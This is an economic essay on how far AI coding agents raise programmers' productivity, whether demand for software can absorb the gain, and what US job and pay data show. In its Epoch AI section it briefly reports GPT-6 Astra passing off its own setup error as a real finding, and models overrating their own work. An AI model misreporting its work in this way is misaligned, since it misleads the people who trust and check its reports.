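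Long runs can be expensive. Cherny told Fortune (2026) that companies should compare an agent's bill with what an engineer would have cost for the same work. His main example was the rewrite of Bun, a programming tool originally written in Zig, so this may be the same project. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report that a Meta employee used 281 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, in 30 days. At the price of the model they used for comparison, those tokens would cost more than $1.4 million. If a coder costs a company $25,000 a month, that would pay for 56 coders for that month.

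In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that by November 2026 models had become even better at work that a computer can check, and harder to test. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better at such tasks than an earlier model, Fable 5.1. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development, but it was uncertain.

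In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met the group's standard for its own employees. The tasks go beyond coding, so the result is better evidence about judgment and reliability than about writing programs.

### The range of gains now

The best measurements of finished software end in spring 2026, and models have improved a good deal since. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, an older Claude model. Everyone had AI, so the 1.8-fold gain measures the benefit of a better model on one easily checked task. The earlier estimates therefore can't simply be multiplied by 1.8.

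The pace of work at Anthropic, where staff can use models before the public does, gives another hint of how much coding time AI saves. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Progress in AI research also depends on computing power and good ideas, so the speedup doesn't directly measure coding time saved.

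A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that AI makes a typical coder 10% to 50% more productive across the whole job. The lower end is based on the small increase in finished work at ordinary companies by March, and the upper end allows for better models and for software missed by counts of finished work. Coders who run agents for much of the day, especially on new projects or work that is easy to check, may be getting two or three times as much done, as Altman reportedly said in 2026. Tenfold gains occur on individual tasks, but none of these studies found one across a coder's whole job.

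## Whether people want much more software

If AI makes a typical coder 10% to 50% more productive, customers have to buy 10% to 50% more software to keep coders as busy as before. That is far less than the 100 or 1,000 times Altman spoke of in 2025, though the required growth will rise as coding agents improve.

Most of the recent figures measure how much software people have made. Fewer measure how much of it anyone uses or pays for, which matters more for coders' work. An app that someone builds in an evening with an agent adds to the total even if nobody downloads or pays for it.

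### The case for unmet demand

In *We are all Product Engineers now* (Seldo, 2026), Laurie Voss, who works in AI evaluation and blogs as Seldo, openly assumes that demand for software is unlimited. His ten-year forecast for the software industry depends on this assumption. He points to the websites of dentists, insurers, schools and government departments, which he thinks are terrible because their owners can't afford better ones at current prices. Many other activities have hardly any software. Small businesses, he writes, run on "a spreadsheet and a group chat and a person who remembers stuff".

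Altman cites coders' high pay as evidence that demand for software is practically infinite, but high pay shows only that coders are scarce relative to the amount of software customers will buy at today's prices. Surgeons are also well paid, though people don't want unlimited surgery.

Unmet demand also has to be very large to make up for a big fall in price. Suppose a good website costs $10,000 and ten of a city's 100 dentists have bought one, for a total of $100,000. If the price falls to $1,000 and the other 90 all buy one, they spend only $90,000. Every dentist then has a website, so further price cuts won't bring in much more money unless dentists find new uses for software, such as a program that fills canceled appointments.

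The small firm's spreadsheet is ambiguous evidence. *Software for One* (Meiklejohn, 2026) points out that people who make spreadsheets are already making useful software for themselves. The firm's owner may want something better but be unable to afford it, or may already have about as much software as the business needs.

Ian Bogost, a game designer and former professional programmer, gives clearer examples of unmet wants. In an essay for The Atlantic, translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *AI编程的悲剧，并不只在于它杀死了软件* (2026), he described building about a dozen small programs with AI. One of them, Beanslaw, records which barbecue restaurants serve the beans and coleslaw he likes. It has a searchable map and filters out Korean barbecue and other styles that don't come with those side dishes. Bogost made it in two days of occasional work, and said it would once have taken him several weeks full-time. When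 a friend asked where everyone else's ratings were, he added them in about an hour, but he never released the app.

Bogost also made a watch timer that he uses every day, a program that monitors his office network and a small wall display for his weather station. No company was likely to make these things for him, so they support Voss's view that plenty of useful software doesn't exist yet. But Bogost had joked for years about making the Beanslaw app and thought it worth the effort only once it took two days. He would hardly have paid a coder for several weeks of work on it.

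Paul Ford, a programmer and writer, said in a New York Times essay quoted in New Savanna's *The future of computer programming is here, and it’s fun* (2026) that he had been finishing side projects that had sat in folders for a decade or longer. Companies have postponed projects too, but anecdotes like this don't show how many of those projects are worth paying for. A backlog can also produce a burst of new software that ends once people have built their old ideas.

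### More apps, but few more downloads

Software production has risen much faster than use. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) gathers public data on whether customers are starting to build software they used to buy. A New York Times article, republished by The Star as *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), gives estimates for Apple's App Store from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, and the blogger Dubach reports the firm's figures for app revenue.

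| Measure | Software made, used or paid for | Change | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New packages for the Python programming language | Made | Growth of 1% a year before coding agents, 23% after | Malo and colleagues |
| Code uploads to GitHub | Made | Up 80% in the year to early 2026 | Malo and colleagues |
| New App Store apps | Made | Up 30% in 2025, then doubled in the first half of 2026 | The Star |
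| App Store downloads | Used | Up 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first half of 2026 | The Star |
| Ratings of new iPhone apps in their first three months | Used | Roughly level between 2024 and 2025 | Demirer and colleagues |
| Revenue from mobile apps other than games | Paid for | Up 21% in 2025, to $85.6 billion | Dubach |

Packages are components that coders publish for others to reuse. Spam and rule changes at the sites that host packages can affect the count, and Malo and colleagues don't claim that agents caused the whole increase.

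The App Store boom began from a low point. Developers released about 890,000 new apps in the record year of 2016 but only 420,000 in 2022. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports that they released 235,800 in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They released about 560,000 in the first half of the year, which means roughly 324,000 in the second quarter, so growth was still accelerating. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) reports that another analytics firm, Appfigures, found a smaller first-quarter increase of 60%.

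Many of the new apps have almost no users. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. For Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

They also conclude that the new apps aren't matching people better with what they want, because a larger share go almost unused. The figures don't establish that. If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with at least ten ratings would still rise by a third, from 8,400 to 11,200. Some people may have found an app that suits them better, even though total use didn't grow.

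Apps that do find users may earn little. Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago, spent about seven weeks making a news app with AI. It got 1,300 downloads and made about $500 in profit. A scrapbooking app that took him about a week got 20,000 downloads and earned $3,000. Both apps add to the software people use, but together they earned less than many coders make in a month.

Consumers' limited time helps explain the flat totals. Someone who starts using a new fitness app will often stop using an old one, so developers can keep releasing apps without adding much to total use.

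### What businesses buy

US national accounts show no broad move away from buying software. According to Malo and colleagues, ready-made packages rose from 46.3% of business software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025. Software that companies' own staff wrote fell from 14% to 13.3%. The rest, custom software that companies commission from outside, fell from 39.7% to 37.1%.

These figures measure software that was paid for, but only as shares of spending, so they don't show whether the total grew. The government also values in-house software by what companies pay the people who write it. If the same staff wrote twice as much at the same pay, the figure wouldn't change.

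Surveys capture some decisions that the accounts miss. The consulting firm McKinsey received 1,719 survey responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. Malo and colleagues cite its finding that 32% of respondents said their organization had skipped a software purchase at least once because coding agents let it build the equivalent itself. The survey didn't measure how much money these organizations saved or whether the tools worked.

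In a separate 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 13,338 people who build software in-house described what it was for. Most made small scripts or internal tools for their teams, while 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors. The first group may be meeting needs that no vendor served. When a company builds its own replacement for a paid product, its employees may use as much software as before while software companies sell less.

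Commercial products are still gaining users in at least one small sample. Malo and colleagues looked at installs through Homebrew, a service for installing software on Macs. Yearly installs of Notion, a program for notes and shared documents, rose from 6,140 in 2019 to 60,782 in 2026. AppFlowy, a free alternative, reached only 2.4% of Notion's total. Bruno, a free alternative to a testing tool called Postman, had 54% as many installs as Postman, but Postman's installs still more than doubled over those years. Installs measure use only loosely, since one person can install a program several times and never open it.

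Business applications, which some people cite as another sign of demand, don't measure how much software is made, used or paid for. Americans filed about 5.7 million of them in 2025, and every new business is a possible software customer. But an application is a request for a tax number, and many applicants never open a business or hire anyone. A house cleaner and a software startup each count once. The total can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

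### The costs that remain when code is cheap

Someone has to keep a program working after an agent has written it. Suppose a team pays $200 a month for a screen recorder. An agent builds a replacement for free, but a coder who costs $100 an hour spends two hours a month fixing it and keeping it compatible with other software. The team saves nothing and takes on the risk that the recorder fails during an important presentation.

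Malo and colleagues set out this comparison as a formula. The cost of building includes writing the program, checking it, moving data into it, hosting it, maintaining it and the expected cost of failures. Better agents clearly reduce the cost of writing the program, but their effect on the other costs is less certain. The paper cites work by He and colleagues in which development sped up at first, while the code became more complex and stayed that way, which can make later changes harder.

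The Craft suite, an open-source project, is an extreme example of developers writing software much faster than they make it dependable. Between September 30 and October 7, 2026, its developers started 12 applications meant to do the work of products such as Adobe Photoshop and Microsoft Word. In 12 days of public development, people and AI agents produced more than 2.6 million lines of code. In the project's own plans, the applications' median rating was 50% ready for real work.

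Security adds to the cost, especially when a program handles customers' data. TechSpot (2026) describes copycat apps and reports that some new apps in the App Store have serious privacy problems or don't work as advertised. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store from 2009 to 2016, warned that the flood of new apps could make it easier to slip in a harmful one. A business that has to check every new program for such problems will want fewer programs than the price of code alone would suggest.

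Platform rules can block software that is easy to write. Bogost wanted his watch timer to keep vibrating until he tapped the screen, as Apple's own timer does, but Apple doesn't let other developers use that alert, so he settled for a single buzz. He also had to pay Apple's $99 annual developer fee. Apple reviews apps before release, and one developer complained in March 2026 of waiting about a month, though Apple said it reviews 90% of submissions within 48 hours. Apple also uses AI to help with reviews and still objects to how some AI-coded apps are built and behave, according to 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* (2026).

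Buyers often keep the software they have, the same inertia that Altman said he had underestimated. A company that changes its accounting software has to move its records and retrain its staff, even if the new program is free. Some customers also prefer to pay for software that is carefully made and supported. *Is there a 'right amount' of AI?* (chipotle, 2026) quotes the technology writer Lex Friedman, who is happy to pay for apps that feel well crafted and come from developers he trusts to keep improving them.

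Others stop buying software once they can make what they want. In *Vibe coding, one year later*, Scheinfeldt (2026) describes using Claude to replace a swimming log that was being discontinued for individual users. His version also records gym workouts, and he says he may never buy an app again. He now has better software, but developers of rival swimming apps have lost a potential customer.

A general AI agent could reduce demand further by doing the work of many separate programs. 虎嗅网's *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (2026) cites data from the investment firm a16z showing that US revenue from productivity apps roughly doubled, mainly because of ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants. Narrower products, such as the writing corrector Grammarly, came under pressure. Only about 3% of American consumers paid for AI themselves in early 2026, so this shift could go much further. The shift adds to software spending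 for now, but the money goes to a few AI companies and may replace purchases from many smaller ones.

### What the missing prices leave open

None of this evidence settles whether software's price elasticity is above 1. A good enough estimate would require prices for comparable software before and after coding became cheaper, and the change in how much customers bought.

The available figures mostly measure the cost of producing code. According to Malo and colleagues, the cheapest AI run that solved at least 60% of a standard set of coding exercises cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. Customers don't necessarily get such savings. Someone writing as chipotle complains that the subscription price of Castro, a podcast app, "skyrocketed" about a year ago.

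The app stores are also a poor measure of the elasticity of demand. The surge in new apps shows how much more people who make software produce when production gets cheaper. Many apps were already free to download, so flat downloads don't show how customers would respond to a price cut.

Price matters more to the customers in Voss's argument, the dentist who wants a better booking system or the small manufacturer who needs a custom program to track stock. There is the least evidence about these customers. Demirer and colleagues exclude internal and other business software from their study of app stores, and the national accounts don't directly measure how much more software companies get for their money.

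Demand for software could plausibly grow enough over a few years to absorb a 10% to 50% productivity gain. Revenue from non-game apps grew by 21% in 2025, although AI assistants contributed much of that growth and higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean more coding. A hundredfold increase in paid-for software would require far more new uses than these figures show.

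## Which work stays with coders

More demand for software gives coders more work only if making it still requires coders. At companies that rely on coding agents, the agents already write most of the code. Coders' prospects there depend on how much of the remaining work agents take over and whether coders do the rest.

### One feature, from request to running product

Suppose an online shop wants its website to try a customer's card again when a payment fails. A company that uses agents heavily would divide the work roughly like this in late 2026:

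| Step | What it involves for this feature | Who does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding what to build | Judging whether retries would save enough sales | People |
| Specifying | Setting how often to retry and when to stop | People, often with an agent's draft |
| Designing | Choosing which part of the system handles retries | People choose, agents suggest |
| Writing | Producing the code | Agents |
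| Testing | Checking that no customer pays twice | Agents run most tests, people decide what matters |
| Reviewing | Looking for mistakes in the finished change | Agents check routine code, people read risky code |
| Releasing | Putting the change on the live site | Automated tools, usually after a person approves |
| Maintaining | Fixing faults and adapting to new card rules | Agents make many fixes, people diagnose hard cases |
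| Answering for failures | Refunding customers and explaining the error | People |

Payments show why the early steps are hard to hand over. Havenlon Labs, in an August 2026 essay on Huxiu, points out that an agent can write payment code quickly but can't settle the company's rules for payments. Someone has to decide who may change an amount, or whether an approval still counts if the customer's account has since changed. The essay also cites a Google developer blog from that month, which said people's work is shifting toward reading, cleaning up and verifying code. According to the blog, people remain responsible for a system's architecture, security and reliability because AI lacks a view of the whole system.

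*The Questions Are the Job* (Hutchison, 2026) describes this division of work in detail. Hutchison, a former Google employee, runs a company called Vycari with one partner. The two have merged more than 2,600 pull requests, and agents do most of the coding. Hutchison writes plans, rules and automatic checks for the agents, and says he is busier than ever.

One of Hutchison's examples is a small program that saves articles to Readwise, a reading service, after checking for duplicates. The agent that wrote it made the program read his entire library on every run. The library included his news feeds, so the program worked through 103,819 feed documents without finishing. Hutchison noticed because he was reading the logs and knew what his account looked like. The agent had no information about what a normal library looked like, and no test would have caught the problem. He also had to ask for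 the better design, a saved list that the program updates a little at a time.

Hutchison also had to design the structure of Vycari's code. After thirty days, agents had filled it with repeated code and created no shared components. Once he had decided on a new structure, they reorganized the code very well. One of their changes moved more than 100,000 lines. He reviewed that change on his phone, relying on tests that had to cover 95% of the code and on other agents that looked for faults.

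He reviews code more closely when a mistake could do more damage. When an agent changes the look of a page, he opens the page and moves on if it looks fine, but he reads every line of a change to the core of the product.

Agents are also taking over more of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can check whether a website's features work, install and test software, and troubleshoot problems on the screen. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, so people can't yet assume its checks are right.

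### The case that people stay necessary

*Coding is solved—now what do we do?* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that Simon Willison, a software engineer for 27 years, thinks the past year transformed the work more than all the earlier ones combined. He still expects experienced engineers to be needed. In a November 2026 interview quoted in *Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026), he listed responsibilities such as knowing what is possible and worth building, weighing trade-offs, and making software fast and secure. He said only the ability to "sit down and type out the code" is fading.

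Willison credits his engineering skills for how quickly he can use agents. He has trouble imagining people without technical expertise making good software for others, as opposed to software for themselves. His experience is good evidence about late 2026, but agents may get better at asking the questions that an experienced engineer now has to raise.

Aaron Levie, chief executive of the online storage company Box, argued in a December 2025 essay on the Jevons effect in office work that companies would use most of their AI for work they would otherwise never have started. He expected that people would still be needed to turn the AI agents' output into something valuable.

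François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, has compared coders to translators. Machines can now translate most texts, but translators still have work, often at lower rates, and much of it is correcting machine output. If coders follow the same path, Altman could be right that they stay busy, though many would earn less. These arguments are only about the direction of change and include no date or number to check them against.

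In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, but that deciding and delivering resist automation in ways that more capable AI won't overcome by itself. In the payment example, the shop has to choose between losing a sale and risking a double charge, because even a perfect programmer couldn't know which it would prefer.

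Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but people remain involved, and it found no significant acceleration of the research as a whole. Schillings (2026), in *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind*, describes work at the lab shifting from writing code to specifying, verifying and designing systems.

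The 88% is the share of changes that people steer, whether they give one sentence of guidance or spend a week correcting an agent. If the other 12% used to take an average amount of time and now take people none, that alone would make coders only about 14% more productive. Any larger gain has to come from people spending less time on the changes they still steer.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, gave AI more credit. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both accounts can be right, because an agent can save days on a change that a person still directs.

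Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and the results give a better idea of what that direction involves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's requirements for staff on average. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

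The models were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about those models. An employee who trusted the write-up would have published a setup error as a real result.

Hong reported that in the November round, the newer Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%. If the tasks and marking were comparable, the top score rose 17 points in about a month. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, however, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and rated their own output above better work by people.

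A model that scores 82% may leave people more than 18% of the work, because the missing requirements may be the hardest ones and somebody has to find the faults before fixing them. But once a model reliably meets the full standard, people can stop doing the task. Epoch has dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step in its daily work.

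### The case that agents take over

Thorsten Ball, a programmer who has written books on interpreters and compilers, expects agents to take over reviewing code as well as writing it. In *What I believe about the future of software development* (September 19, 2026), he predicted that "code review will die" and added that it was already dead. He expects models to write code so well that a person couldn't find a fault in it within a reasonable time. People would then review only how the parts of a system fit together, and most bugs would come from asking for the wrong thing.

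Most companies still reviewed code in 2026. Google's engineers still had to approve the code that AI generated, and review was the bottleneck at the companies that Chen and Stratton studied. Ball did not say when review would end, and he expects new kinds of software to take a generation to replace the old.

Hutchison's Readwise problem partly supports Ball's view. The code did what the agent wrote it to do, and a reviewer who read it line by line could easily have approved it. Hutchison found the fault by watching the program run. But he needed to understand the system to recognize it, and Ball agrees that such knowledge will matter. Ball thinks "the craft of building software will be more important than ever", while the craft of writing code will disappear. He expects some people will still have jobs writing code in ten years, much as some still work with ASP, an old Microsoft technology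 for websites, but he doubts that many readers would want those jobs.

Laurie Voss, writing as Seldo five days before Ball, goes further and assumes that agents will take over the entire development process within ten years. He concedes that they are mediocre at everything after writing the code, but sees no structural barrier to their improving. He expects them to take over review and maintenance soon, then releasing software and keeping it running as the number of users grows. He lists three tasks as possibly safe: deciding what to build, defining what counts as good, and making software a pleasure to use, though he is least sure about the last.

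Voss's evidence is the speed of recent progress. On tests in which agents fix real bugs, the best models' scores rose from about 50% to about 95% in two years. On harder tests, which make it less likely that a model saw the answers in training, they score about 59%. These tests measure only part of maintenance, because the agent starts with a known bug. Maintenance also includes noticing bugs that nobody has reported, as Hutchison did when he saw that his program never finished.

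Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He said people would still specify and design programs at first, but AI would eventually take over those tasks too.

The first deadline passed in September 2025. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated about 50% of Google's new code by that fall and 75% by April 2026, a month after the second deadline. At Anthropic itself, AI wrote more than 80% of the code that went into production by May 2026, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*.

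Elsewhere the share appears to be lower. In a survey by Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, technology professionals estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025 (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) gives 47%, from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which also makes coding tools. Both figures rely on what coders report, but they suggest that Amodei was right about the direction and more than a year too early for the industry as a whole.

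Amodei's other forecast, which he gave to Axios in May 2025, was that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, so by May 2030 at the latest. Voss cites evidence that employers have hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, but the measured drop is far short of half. Because Amodei said only that this "could" happen, a mild outcome in 2030 wouldn't strictly prove him wrong.

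### How many coders the remaining work needs

Willison and Voss disagree mainly about the steps after the code is written, and their disagreement greatly affects how much software customers must buy to keep coders busy. Suppose a coder's 40-hour week consists of 10 hours of deciding, specifying and designing, 13 of writing, 9 of testing and reviewing, and 8 of releasing and maintaining. If agents take over only the writing, 27 hours of work remain, and demand has to grow to about 1.5 times its current level to fill the week again. If agents take over everything after the design, 10 hours remain and demand has to quadruple. Voss's forecast therefore depends much more on his other assumption, that demand for software is unlimited.

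Coders may not keep those 10 hours of work. Product managers, designers and customers already make many of the decisions, and Ball expects the separate roles of product manager, designer and engineer to disappear. He thinks engineers who only pass requests to agents and report the results will no longer be valuable. A product manager who learns to direct agents could also do the combined job. In the payment example, a coder has an advantage because someone who has never dealt with a double charge may not think to forbid it. But the shop's manager may know more than any coder about what a program that schedules the shop's staff should do.

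The need for someone to take responsibility doesn't guarantee coders jobs either. A company can't sue or dismiss an AI agent, so a person has to answer for failures, but that person could be the shop's owner. Owners who can't judge the risks without coders will keep them, but they may need very few. Hutchison and his partner produced 1.1 million lines of new code in two months, which would once have taken a far larger team.

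Indian outsourcing companies such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys are tying more of their fees to results instead of hours worked, according to Reuters reporting that Havenlon Labs cites. Their customers want steep price cuts now that work takes fewer hours, and are using AI to bring some of it in-house. A company that charges by result no longer earns more by assigning extra people to a project. It also bears more of the cost when software fails, so it has good reason to keep coders who prevent failures.

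### Software made without coders

Altman's favorite example of new demand may involve no coders. In Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"*, he described a man who had used GPT-5.6 to make software for one kind of task in a tiny industry and sold it to 50 people for about $500 a month. Altman said it "would have cost you millions of dollars" to pay software engineers for the same work. He implied, but didn't say, that the man couldn't program.

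If 50 customers each pay $500 a month, the product brings in $300,000 a year. At that rate, it would take almost seven years of revenue to recover a development cost of $2 million. Hardly anyone would have hired a team to build it at that price, so the product adds to the world's software without taking a job from a coder.

But Altman's estimate of "millions" may be too high. If a freelancer could have built the product for $100,000, it would have paid for itself in four months. The man might well have hired one, in which case AI took paid work from a coder. So Altman's account is better news for coders if his cost estimate is right, although even then the product created no new work for them.

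The effect also depends on what the 50 customers did before. If they used spreadsheets, their $300,000 is new spending on software. If they canceled subscriptions to a competing product, the company that makes it has less money to pay its own coders.

Coders might get work from the product later, if a customer demands a security review or the program slows down as its records pile up. By Willison's reasoning, the owner will need a specialist to keep the software good enough for other people. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) similarly argues that people can't hand their understanding of software over to AI. He accepts that nobody needs to read the code of a prototype or a program for personal use, but that exception doesn't cover a product with 50 paying customers. Altman is more optimistic about going without specialists. He told Axios that with GPT-6 Astra, a company's owner has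 "genius-level employees in every area of expertise", which would presumably cover maintenance.

Even if Willison is right, each product needs little help. Five hours a week from a coder who charges $100 an hour would cost $26,000 a year, about 9% of the product's revenue. Eight such products would provide one full-time job, so employing 100,000 coders would take 800,000 products. Their combined revenue would be $240 billion a year, nearly three times what all mobile apps other than games earned in 2025. A few of the products may grow into companies with their own development teams, which would add more jobs than thousands of small products.

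Altman gave Axios a second example, a computer game made with Astra that perhaps only OpenAI's employees would find funny. He thinks it has real economic value to a few thousand people, too few to have justified the cost of a full game before. A game like that may create no later work, because its maker can leave it as it is.

The Next Web points out that nobody has shown how many such businesses survive a year, how much they earn or whether their customers keep paying. Investors are betting on them anyway, and in July 2026 valued Emergent, whose platform lets people build software with AI, at $1.5 billion. Axios is more cautious about how many people will try. In its experience, AI makes a real difference only to the very small percentage of people who have ideas and can act on them.

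Survival will be hard because the products are cheap for others to make too. If one person can build a program without a team, so can a rival or one of the 50 customers, and a $6,000 annual bill gives customers a good reason to try. The owner's advantage then has to come from knowing the industry and finding buyers. Coders who start companies face the same problem, and Willison told Rachitsky that every engineer now needs a co-founder who does marketing.

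## What jobs and pay data show

The official count of American software developers rose 10%, from 1.53 million in May 2022 to 1.69 million in May 2025, as AI became able to write much of their code. But the number of computer programmers fell 16% in the last year of that period. Both groups make software for a living, so people on either side of the argument can cite these data.

### Programmers and developers

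The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* describes developers as people who work out what users need, design a program and plan how its parts fit together. Programmers turn those plans into code. If an insurer wants customers to upload photos of damaged cars, a developer decides how the claims system should store and check the photos, and a programmer writes the code. One person often does both kinds of work, and the official category depends on how the employer describes the job.

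| Occupation | Jobs, May 2025 | Change in a year | Average annual pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | Up 2% | $148,100 |
| Software testers and quality analysts | 186,740 | Down 6.5% | $111,490 |
| Computer programmers | 92,230 | Down 16% | $105,170 |
| Web developers | 70,190 | Down 11% | $98,770 |

The job counts and pay come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The percentage changes come from Laurie Voss's July 2026 blog post, *AI has torched the market for junior programmers*. They work out to a gain of about 33,000 jobs for developers and a loss of about 39,000 across the other three occupations. The total number of coders, if it includes testers, therefore hardly changed in a year when US employment grew by 0.8%.

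The figures provide little evidence about coding agents, which few companies used before May 2025. The bureau also combines three years of survey responses, so sudden changes in the jobs companies fill take time to appear. Its figures exclude the self-employed.

Programmer jobs were declining long before AI could do the work. An older table from the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions lists 271,200 of them nationally in around 2016. About 60% of those jobs were gone by May 2024. Voss concludes that jobs writing code to someone else's specification are vanishing, while jobs that require judgment about what code should exist are growing. That fits how companies now divide work with AI agents. But employers could produce the same numbers by retitling programmers as developers.

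Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, points out that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021. He is right that there was no collapse by then, but a profession can avoid mass unemployment and still have much less work for newcomers.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of developers to grow by another 10% by 2035, while its *Employment Projections* (2026) puts growth across all occupations at 3.5%. These projections deserve caution because the bureau's *Computer Programmers*, from an earlier edition, projected a 6% decline in programmer jobs over the decade to 2034, much less than the 16% drop in a single year.

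### Job openings

Job advertisements provide more recent data than the official counts. On the job site Indeed, software openings more than doubled during the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, then fell sharply. By February 2025 they were about 34% below their level five years earlier, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). Over the same five years, openings fell 19% in marketing and 7% in banking and finance, but rose 10% across all jobs.

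Software openings have recovered somewhat since. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), an index that sets February 2020 at 100, rose from 66 in February 2025 to 72 in May 2026. Voss dates the low point to May 2025 and counts 13 straight months of increases after it. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported a 15% rise in US software listings, led by senior and AI-related jobs.

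Employers were therefore advertising for more coders while agents were spreading, as Altman's forecast implies. But the recovery started from a very low level. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm, software postings in June 2026 were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for all jobs were back to about where they had been before the pandemic.

The recovery extends beyond the US. Indeed Hiring Lab found that software's share of all postings had risen in most of the large developed economies it analyzed, but not in Germany or France.

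India's outsourcing companies, which employ large numbers of coders to work for foreign clients, are under more pressure. Wipro, HCLTech and Cognizant are also moving away from hourly fees, according to the Reuters report that Havenlon Labs relays. Their large workforces are becoming less of an advantage as AI does more of the work. If AI cuts the hours on each project by 30%, a company needs 43% more projects to keep the same staff busy. The report covers prices and contracts, so it doesn't establish whether these companies employ fewer coders.

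### The Stanford payroll study

A job advertisement also shows only an intention to hire. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), cites research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs that they are less serious about filling. Their study uses payroll records instead.

Their records come from ADP, a company that processes pay for other employers. They first published their results in August 2025. The latest revision follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up or do. They then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

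Since 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations now have 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022). The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

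The shortfall covers every exposed occupation, including customer service, so it doesn't measure the loss of coding jobs. It persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations and technology firms.

The gap opened mainly because companies hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to quit or lose their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The researchers also used data on how people use Anthropic's Claude to separate work that AI automates from work it assists. Young people's employment weakened where automation was common, but employment held steady or grew where AI mainly assisted, especially for experienced workers.

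The evidence that AI caused the gap is weaker. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with those in the least exposed fifth.

| What the researchers held constant | Gap in employment growth | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points | 7 points either way |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | 8 points |
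| Remote work | 15.2 points | 9 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points | 10 points |
| All three | 8.0 points | 11 points |

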